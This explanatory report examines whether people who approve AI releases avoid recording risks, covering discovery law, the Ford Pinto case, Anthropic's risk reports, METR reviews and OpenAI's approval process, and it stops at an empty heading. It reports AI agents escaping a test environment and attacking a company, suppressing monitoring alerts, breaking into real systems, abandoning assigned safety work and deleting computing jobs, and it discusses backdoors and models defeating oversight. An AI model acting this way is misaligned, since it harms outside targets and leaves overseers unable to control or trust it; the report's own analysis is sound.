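# Do the people who approve AI deployments avoid writing down risks they could be blamed for?

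## What a sign-off record is and how it can expose the person who writes it

Before an AI developer releases a model, people inside the company, and sometimes outside it, test the model for dangerous behaviour and decide whether the results permit release. A sign-off is the recorded approval, by a named person or body, for the system to be used or released. It draws on other records, including test reports, risk assessments and messages between colleagues. If the model later causes harm, people looking for someone to blame may read any of these records, including the sign-off. The question is whether the writers, knowing this, leave risks out.

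Five roles matter to a sign-off record. A red-teamer attacks the model to find inputs that draw out harmful behaviour, and writes up what worked. An evaluator runs planned tests, for instance of hacking skill, and reports and interprets the scores. An internal reviewer compares these findings with the company's rules and recommends release, delay or more safeguards. The approving executive writes the sign-off itself, which may be only a line. An outside assessor, from a government institute or a private firm, tests the model or checks the company's reasoning and reports on it. Companies divide the work differently, and one person may hold two roles. The practice is also new, and *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recounts how the call for new safety practices grew after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

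Some developers write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whatever the document, its author has to choose how to express risk. The author can give an explicit probability, which is a number or numerical range such as 2% or 1 to 5%, or a verbal risk level, which is a phrase such as "low" or "very low" with no number attached.

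Personal exposure is the harm an individual could face (loss of a job, damage to their reputation, a lawsuit, a prosecution) if someone later uses their record against them. Accountability aversion means leaving out, softening or delaying a recorded judgment to reduce that exposure. Because this definition includes a motive, a missing number is not enough to establish accountability aversion.

### How a record turns into exposure

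During discovery in a US civil lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, including emails and chat messages that the writers expected to stay private. AI staff have already been exposed this way. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, described newly unsealed court evidence in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Those warnings concerned publishers' business, not safety testing, but a company would have to hand over a relevant risk assessment in the same way.

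The main exception is legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain communications, such as requests for a lawyer's advice, out of court. Its protection for safety testing is uncertain. According to *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most courts look at a communication's primary purpose. Red-teaming aimed mainly at compliance with a specific law has a good claim to privilege. A judgment written to help an executive decide on a launch date looks much more like a business communication.

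Once a document is in court, it can prove what the company knew. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) shows how much such evidence can matter. In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered disfiguring burns. Ford's own crash tests had shown fuel tanks puncturing at 21 miles per hour, and the court listed repairs totaling $15.30 per car that would have made the tank safe in a similar collision.

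The victims could win compensation without proving that Ford knew of the danger. The Gray family's claim rested on strict liability alone, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product whether or not it was at fault. But to win punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, a plaintiff had to show that the defendant "was aware of the probable dangerous consequences" and deliberately failed to avoid them. The jury gave Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

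Sign-offs formed part of the proof. Engineers "signed off" to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs, up to two vice presidents and finally Lee Iacocca. The crash results had gone up the same chain, so the sign-offs and test reports together showed who had approved the car and what they knew. Concerns that had never been written down also came out in court. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, recounted conversations from years earlier in which two engineers voiced concern about the fuel system and complained that management would not pay to change it.

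California applied similar reasoning to AI in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over an incident in July in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". It quotes current and former employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, a phrase the state's lawyers used even though it contains no number. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, noted that the suit also cites OpenAI's own report of internal agents suppressing monitoring alerts. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

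These are allegations, and they give people reasons both for and against writing less. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, reported growing legal risk after the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity, which suggests that candour can increase legal risk. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for disclosing too little, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

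In both lawsuits, the money at stake is a company's. Ford, not Iacocca, owed the punitive damages. Individuals are mostly exposed in other ways. A published judgment can name the approvers, a record can leak without a lawsuit, or an employer can dismiss someone for writing an inconvenient memo. Outside researchers face something similar to dismissal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes AI companies suspending researchers who report flaws.

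Hindsight makes this exposure worse, because people who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. A recorded 3% chance of an accident looks like an admission if others judge the writer by how things turned out (outcome accountability), but it is a defence if they judge how well the writer reasoned (process accountability) and the record gives good reasons for the estimate.

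Juries may not distinguish the two. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. They also anchored on the value the company had placed on safety, and punished it more when that value was higher. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the public outcry over Ford's decision to forgo an eleven-dollar alteration. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, had criticized related work by Reid Hastie and Viscusi, which held that jurors cannot escape hindsight. Judges may do better, since a sample of state judges in Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk. The companies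 in the 2000 study had put a price on injuries, which a reviewer who writes "3%" has not done, so the study supports a fear of written cost-benefit analysis more directly than a fear of numbers.

### Casper's argument

In *The 6D effect*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper bases practical advice on the law of discovery. He argues that it is hard to hold a company liable for a risk when nobody can prove the company knew of it, and that a single email from an employee can supply the proof. Ignoring the danger then becomes expensive, so the company has a reason to act. For the same reason, the company would prefer that nobody send the email. Casper writes that companies often avoid discussing risk in permanent media. He urges employees to insist on documented discussion, and frontier AI developers to adopt explicit policies of recording all talk of risk.

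Casper's three court examples vary in strength. The Pinto case fits, except that knowledge of the danger decided the punishment and was not needed for compensation. The second, over the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, ended in a settlement, so it does not establish what the ignored warnings would have proved at trial. Casper is mistaken about the third, *Hardwick v. 3M*, a suit over the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. He describes it as ending in a ruling against the company, but an appeals court ordered the case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction in November 2023, according to the American Bar Association's *Sixth Circuit Vacates District Court's Class Certification*.

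The mechanism does not depend on that one example, but it describes a company's incentives, which differ from an employee's. Casper suggests that staff who suffer retaliation for documenting a danger may have legal recourse. That depends on whether the document counts as a protected report, meaning a safety report that cannot legally be used to punish the person who made it. An employee who doubts this protection may, like the company, prefer not to write the danger down.

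### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A reviewer believes that a model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm after release. If harm occurs and the record says "3%", the reviewer takes the blame with probability 0.6. If the record says "low", the probability is 0.3, because the word is easier to explain away. Blame costs the reviewer 100 units. The expected personal costs are:

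- writing "3%": 0.03 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.8 units
- writing "low": 0.03 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.9 units

Writing "low" halves the reviewer's expected loss. Suppose also that an executive delays any release with a risk above 2%. Serious harm would mean a loss of 20,000 units for everyone affected, while a delay means a loss of 200 but allows repairs that lower the risk to 1%. The executive's rule is then sensible, because delaying has the lower expected loss exactly when the risk exceeds 2%. At a risk of 3%, releasing at once has an expected loss of 600 units. Delaying has an expected loss of 400, with 200 from the delay and 200 from the remaining risk. If the executive reads "low" as 1%, the model is released, and the reviewer has saved 0.9 units but added 200 to the expected loss of others. Writing "low" for this reason is a defensive decision, which means choosing an option the decider thinks is worse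 for the organisation or patient because it is safer for the decider.

The calculation above assumes that the model is released whatever the reviewer writes. Suppose instead that the reviewer knows writing "3%" will trigger the delay, which lowers the risk to 1%. The expected blame for writing "3%" is then 0.01 × 0.6 × 100, or 0.6 units, compared with 0.9 for writing "low". The reviewer is now better off being honest, unless colleagues punish the reviewer for the delay by more than 0.3 units. On these assumptions, reviewers are most tempted to be vague when the launch already looks settled.

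The weakest inputs are the 0.6 for a number and the 0.3 for a word, and some evidence suggests that they should be swapped. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people to imagine acting on a financial adviser's forecast. Some read that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, others that it had "about a 20% chance". When the stock rose anyway, the adviser who had given the number was rated more credible, by almost one standard deviation on a scale that combined accuracy, trust and credit or blame. When the stock did not rise, the adviser who had used the word was rated more credible. A release that goes wrong resembles the first situation. With the values swapped, the writer loses 0.9 units by writing "3%" and 1.8 by writing "low".

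Still, the participants were judging an imaginary adviser, and there was no opposing lawyer to quote the figure. In their research review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel report that people often prefer to convey uncertainty in words, and that words can help them keep their credibility after a mistake. A reviewer who expects that protection will write "low" even if a number would have been safer.

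It is also uncertain whether the executive would read "low" as 1%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people often misread what a sender means by a verbal probability. Dhami and Mandel describe a tendency to overestimate small chances when they are put into words, such as a 2 in 100 chance of a drug side effect. An executive with that tendency might read "low" as 10%. The 3% model would then be delayed, as it should be, but only by luck. A model whose reviewer wrote "low" and meant 1% would also be delayed, wasting 200 units.

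### The approver and the person who warns

A reviewer who argues against a release is less exposed than one who shares responsibility for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewer writes "10%, recommend delay" and the executive overrules the advice. If harm follows, the document shows that the reviewer objected, so the probability of blame might be 0.05. The reviewer's expected loss is then 0.03 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.15 units, far below that of writing either "3%" or "low". The executive is worse off than before, because they approved the release over a written objection.

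The incentive has therefore reversed, and the reviewer now gains by exaggerating the risk. The reviewer believed the risk was 3% and wrote 10%. Nobody is likely to catch this, because a release without an incident is consistent with both figures. The restraint on exaggeration comes later, if executives learn that a reviewer always predicts trouble and stop listening. Exaggeration has the same motive as accountability aversion but falls outside its definition, and a study that looked only for missing or softened warnings would overlook it.

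Most people in an approval chain are in a position both to approve work and to warn the people above them. A Ford engineer who signed off to a supervisor was approving a component, and if he passed on a bad test result, he was also warning the supervisor. He would have been safest if he approved as little as possible in the record and mentioned every danger.

### Other reasons for a missing number

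A record can lack an explicit probability for reasons unrelated to blame. The table lists five such reasons and the evidence that would favour each over accountability aversion.

| Reason | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| No base rate: nothing comparable has happened often enough to count | The reviewer cannot give a figure even anonymously, but gives figures for risks with a track record |
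| Fear of false precision | The reviewer willingly writes a wide range, such as 0.1 to 5% |
| Security: the figure could help an attacker | The restricted version contains the number and only the public copy lacks it |
| Trade secrets | Outsiders bound by confidentiality see the number, and the cuts follow commercial value |
| Habit | Adding a box for a percentage to the form produces percentages, with no change in legal protection |

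Accountability aversion predicts that reviewers' private estimates differ from what they write, and that the gap narrows when reviewers are better protected. Anonymity alone is an imperfect test because it also spares people embarrassment over a figure that sounds too exact. A change in legal protection, with the same form and audience, would better separate accountability aversion from embarrassment.

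Several rival explanations have support. Dhami and Mandel report that people find words easier and more natural than numbers, and tend to use them when uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about a new AI model is of that kind, so even reviewers with nothing to fear would probably describe risk levels in words. The same review describes physicians who relied less on words when a drug's side effects were more severe, which a simple fear of blame doesn't easily explain. Confidentiality also keeps some people from speaking. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), researchers managed to interview only 12 practitioners, some of whom declined to answer certain questions because of non-disclosure agreements with their employers.

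As of December 2026, no known study compares what AI reviewers record about a model with what they privately believe. The closest work provides only weak evidence. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review, says only that practitioners "could plausibly" worry that documenting harms would create legal or publicity risks. It also reports that some resist the task because they feel unqualified to speculate. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers approached 37 people about how they consider hazards and spoke to eight. The researchers suspected that liability made the subject sensitive, and two participants asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval to speak. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), based on five participants, found that candid talk about risk was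 common among practitioners but hard to get "on the record". In these last two studies, people were reluctant to talk to outside researchers, which is weak evidence of what they write for their own managers.

A closer example comes from *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of how doctors regard the legal risks of AI tools, though it involves a user of such a tool, not a reviewer. One physician was willing to give the tool written feedback only by repeating text already in the medical notes. The physician feared that writing anything more might imply legal responsibility for the tool's content: "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's."

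## Anthropic's risk reports: who approves them and how they state risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes both its procedure for approving risk assessments and redacted versions of the assessments, which it calls Risk Reports. Readers can therefore compare what the company asks its staff to record with what it publishes. The procedure is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that took effect on July 8, 2026. After a pilot in October 2025, the company published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August.

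Anthropic promises a new Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model on public release at a chosen date and some models that only its own staff use. It continues to release models between reports, but if one is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approves the relevant decisions to develop or deploy models.

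### From draft to approval

The policy sets out four steps for each Risk Report:

1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The drafters may revise the report in response.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models.
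4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors.

The chief executive and the officer would find it hard to deny later that they knew of an objection, because the staff comments reach them with the report and then go to the board and the trustees. If a commenter warns of a danger that later materialises, the two approvers are in the position of the executive in the earlier worked example, who overruled a written objection, and the commenter is less likely to be blamed.

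That should encourage criticism, but the policy asks commenters to find faults in the argument and does not ask how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone could attack the evidence for a "low" rating without revealing whether they would have said 1% or 10%. The policy's list of required contents also omits internal disagreement, so the public may never see an objection that reaches the trustees.

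Each report must also discuss how staff decided to put models into internal use between reports, and whether those decisions still "appear reasonable" in light of new information. This review combines process accountability with some outcome accountability. An approver who expects it has good reason to record an argument but less reason to record a precise estimate.

The word "high" on the verbal scale can trigger extra requirements under the policy. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a "high" risk across the industry, and wants to proceed partly because other developers would create much of that risk anyway, it must add an analysis of its competitors and of its own efforts to promote regulation. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy has no similar rule separating "very low"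 from "low", so a drafter who wanted to avoid trouble would have much more reason to avoid "high" than to argue over the lower levels.

### Staff reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate, record its findings, update the board every quarter and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anthropic (2026) announced in March, in its online log of changes to the policy, that staff could also make informal inquiries about possible violations.

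This channel is for reporting breaches of the policy. A drafter who thinks "low" should read "moderate" is disagreeing with colleagues, which is not obviously a breach. The protection is also only a promise by the company.

Anthropic must share the full text of each report with at least 200 employees. Everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal cuts. Before July 2026 that whole group was entitled to the full text, and Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Employees who receive the full text can compare it with the public version, which makes it harder to publish a softer conclusion than the one the approvers saw. But any of them could also leak the report or testify about it, so a drafter who worries about exposure might be more guarded in the full text too.

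The policy requires a full outside review only if both Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

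In a full review, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like it. The trust approves the choice of reviewers. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say whether they disagree with any key claim and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic may restrict what they publish only to protect confidential information.

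### Four documents, one kind of rating

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The release named four authors and two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. It included the internal review and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and then the first full *Risk Report* (2026). The second full *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. All four reports assess roughly the same risk, though the August report calls it misalignment in high-stakes settings rather than sabotage.

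| Document | Names on the front | Rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Four authors, two internal reviewers | Very low, "but not fully negligible" |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Company only | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Company only | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Company only | "Low" |

All four ratings give the risk level in words rather than numbers. The wording hardly changed after the reports stopped naming their authors at the front. This is evidence against the simple explanation that people avoid numbers because their names are attached, but it is weak because the later writers may just have copied the pilot's format, and because a court could find out who drafted an unsigned report.

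The February Risk Report also rates the risk from automated research as "very low", the risk that models help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons of that kind as "low", with "substantial uncertainty". It illustrates some of its terms with examples. Serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

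One footnote in the February report does define a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe numerically, as, for example, a proportional increase of 50% or more, such as from 2% to 3%. That number describes how much damage successful sabotage would do, and the report gives no comparable figure for "very low".

When Anthropic introduced the reports, it said on its policy page that they "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. "Quantify" is too strong a word for a verbal scale, which only ranks risks. Readers can tell that "low" is worse than "very low", but not whether it is twice or fifty times as bad. The policy calls for an analysis of the remaining risk, an overall assessment and a judgment of whether the benefits justify that risk, and an author can supply all of these without giving an explicit probability.

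### The August formula

The August report comes closer to quantifying risk because it sets out a formula. It defines misalignment, roughly, as internal processing that is unethical, illegal or contrary to the developer's stated principles, in a way that could affect what the model does. Mowshowitz explains in his commentary that the report divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what the company has reason to think exists. The other two kinds are unknown and severe. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

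For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three terms:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The report's headings give verbal levels for most of these terms. In the last row, a single claim covers the first two terms together.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | How much harm? | Do safeguards prevent the harm? |
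|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | (same claim) | "Likely" |

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can estimate its terms. The definitions he discusses, which he found helpful, distinguish kinds of misalignment, but none gives a numerical range for "low" or "very low".

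As a made-up example, suppose that all three terms in a product are rated "low", with harm measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe. A reader who takes "low" to mean 1% gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Another who takes it to mean 10% gets one in a thousand, so a tenfold difference in how they read the word becomes a thousandfold difference in the risk. In general, if two readers differ by a factor of *k* on each of three terms, they differ by *k*³ on the product.

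No row in the August table consists of three "low" terms, so the row for pervasive misalignment is a fairer test. Assuming the harm is a full catastrophe, the risk is 0.02% if "very unlikely" means 0.1% and "somewhat likely" to work means the safeguards fail 20% of the time, but 2% if those figures are 5% and 40%. Both readings fit ordinary English, yet the resulting risks differ by a factor of 100, and an executive could reasonably approve a model at the lower risk and refuse it at the higher one.

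The terms also depend on one another. The report's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the company's oversight. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic concedes several other claims would fail if this one were false. He also rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment, arguing that if such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it.

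His objection can also be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models can hide what they are doing. If they cannot hide it, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1%, and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If they can hide it, the figures are 20% and 90%. Averaging each term separately gives a 2.9% chance of misalignment and an 18% failure rate for the safeguards, which multiply to about 0.5%. But the correct calculation keeps the two situations apart:

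- models cannot hide it: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.09%
- models can hide it: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.8%

The total is 1.89%, more than three times as much. The formula still holds if its author estimates the rate at which safeguards fail when misalignment occurs, which is 65% in this example. An author who wrote down 18% would have to explain where the number came from, so a colleague could catch the mistake more easily than if the author had written "somewhat likely."

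Combining the individual risk ratings into an overall one causes a similar difficulty. The report's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in a model, is "low". Mowshowitz observes that this alone keeps the overall rating from being below "low". Yet according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the levels overlap.

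### The move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain. According to ai.rud.is, the most important incident came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In late July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with their normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 17 of the 19 actions. The most serious of the 19 was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The report covers Anthropic's models only up to July 15, before the tests took place, and the company had not yet read the transcripts.

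A desire to avoid blame would have led to a milder rating, so the increase is evidence against that motive here, though not conclusive evidence. If the company had stayed at "very low" and another such incident had followed, it would have been open to serious blame, while moving up one undefined step had few consequences for it under its own rules. The company could have raised the rating out of caution, self-protection or both. If the report had given probabilities, readers could at least have seen how large the increase was.

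The other ratings are also hard to compare. The blog post on ai.rud.is counts two ratings as having risen, for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons, and lists automated research as staying at "low". But the February report rated automated research "very low". Anthropic may have revised that rating in between, or the blogger may have missed the difference between the two labels.

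Anthropic wrote of its August rating for automated research that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its confidence fell because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. With a probability range, Anthropic could have shown this by widening the range, but with a label it could only keep the rating or change it. The "Model 2" in Axios' title is an internal model slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

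### Possible reasons for avoiding numbers

Anthropic has explained its reluctance to forecast in related cases. In October 2024 it dropped a rule that required a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and more dangerous future ones, saying in its change log that evaluation science was not yet "mature enough to make confident predictions" of how large the margin should be. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of its threshold for automated research, but admitted on its policy page that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

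Section 1 listed these explanations as a missing base rate and a fear of false precision. But someone who fears false precision should still be willing to give a wide range, and the ratings contain no ranges either. Anthropic states its judgments in words but gives numbers for what it has measured. According to Mowshowitz, the August report scores Model 2 at 62.8% on a test of how far it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The report also gives precise rates for how much internal activity the company monitors.

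In at least one exception, the February sabotage report puts a rough number on an intuition. Anthropic's staff had an intuition that their training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power, but they had no exact definition of "narrow". They asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each task from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage such behaviour. No task scored above 18, apart from a few on which the scoring failed. But these scores were reassuring, and no employee had to defend them as a personal estimate because they came from a model.

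Individual Anthropic employees sometimes give alarming probabilities in public. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such estimate, made after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The estimate was about AI in general, so a lawyer would find it much less useful than a 10% estimate for a particular model in a report that the chief executive had approved. The researcher's openness therefore doesn't show that the people drafting the risk reports would be equally open.

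### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these documents several times, and its published disagreements are the clearest dissent on record. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was fairly positive and found the evidence generally clear, though some parts needed more analysis. METR was harsher about the section of the February Risk Report that rated the risk from automated research "very low". In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers wrote that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". They were criticizing the argument for the rating, which could still be correct.

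METR's November review of the same topic in the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached a different conclusion. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic revised its main threshold for automated research on July 8, one week before the report's coverage date. The revision made clear that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Changing a definition can also keep an uncomfortable statement out of a record, without anyone having to alter an estimate. Mowshowitz expects AI developers to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that the bar for such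 changes should be much higher. In Anthropic's favour, it published the change and its reasoning before the report came out.

METR also stated its conclusion as a verbal risk level, "low". Its reviewers had not approved any of the models and would presumably take less of the blame if one caused harm, so their wording suggests that habit, or the difficulty of the estimate, explains much of the missing precision.

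The reviewers were not entirely independent of Anthropic, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, and they expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

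The November work gave METR much more access, but readers could see less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its reviewers had considered most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. Since outsiders bound by confidentiality saw the material, trade secrecy explains these cuts better than fear of blame does.

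### The failures that Anthropic disclosed

The August report's account of Anthropic's own mistakes is the strongest evidence against a general habit of leaving out awkward facts. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software meant to block dangerous biological requests did not work on conversations with contractors who rate Claude's answers. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, gives the scale as about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting meant for internal testing had switched off both the blocking and the log of suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, examined 62 flagged ones that were not part of authorised testing, and found no harmful misuse.

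This failure undermined an earlier rating. The February report cited such filters among its reasons for rating the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", but the filters were off for all these contractors at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the August report downgraded the February verdict. The February assessment had left out the contractor system, and the company had not noticed the fault. The omission therefore came from ignorance, though someone reading the record later could easily mistake it for an attempt to avoid blame.

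Other disclosures were just as unflattering. A group of Claude agents working on a safety experiment decided to stop looking for new techniques and recorded the decision in a shared notebook, which no person checked for three days. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company also admitted that its scoring software had sometimes received models' private reasoning during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

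A company that wanted to minimise its exposure would have left much of this out. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He added the condition that the company was not silently omitting the worst. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because the public version withholds one incident entirely for safety reasons, along with specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

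The disclosures are also more informative about the company than about its employees. The two blogs attribute the failures to a setting, a data system or an unnamed employee. Employees risk little personal blame when they admit a collective mistake in a report without listed authors, and they would risk more by writing "I put this at 3%" under their own names. The August report's candour about incidents is therefore not good evidence that the people who wrote it would sign such an estimate.

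After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, members of the US Congress asked for details. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar called what the company had disclosed "troubling on its own terms". The office noted that one incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A drafter who saw that letter might well conclude that the next report should disclose less.

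Outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to a break-in it had missed. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth. This break-in dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Both February reports had assessed Opus 4.6 before anyone at the company knew about the break-in.

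## OpenAI: its approval procedure and the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has one group of people recommend safeguards for a risky model and another decide whether to accept the advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets out three roles:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs.
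2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The April 2025 version of the framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches "Critical", the same standard applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

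The advisory group can judge that a risk is small enough without saying how large it is. A joint recommendation can also hide disagreement unintentionally. Suppose five members privately put the chance of serious harm at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and all agree that OpenAI should delay a release if the risk exceeds 3%. Three of the five would recommend release, although the average estimate is 5.8%, nearly twice the limit. If the group passes on only the majority's advice, the executives never learn that one member put the risk at 20%. A dissenting member who wanted protection from later blame would ask the group to record the dissent.

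Directors have a different reason to be careful about what they write. California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, on the condition that its directors consider only that mission when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised the restructuring, points out that directors are therefore not allowed to weigh stockholders' financial interests in those decisions. A director who did consider revenue would have good reason to keep it out of the minutes. The record would then omit one of the director's reasons for the decision, even if it contained an honest estimate of the risk.

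The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has added Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The board's chair expects him to strengthen the committee's work. A director with that background is more likely to notice a vague risk assessment.

### New reviews in 2026

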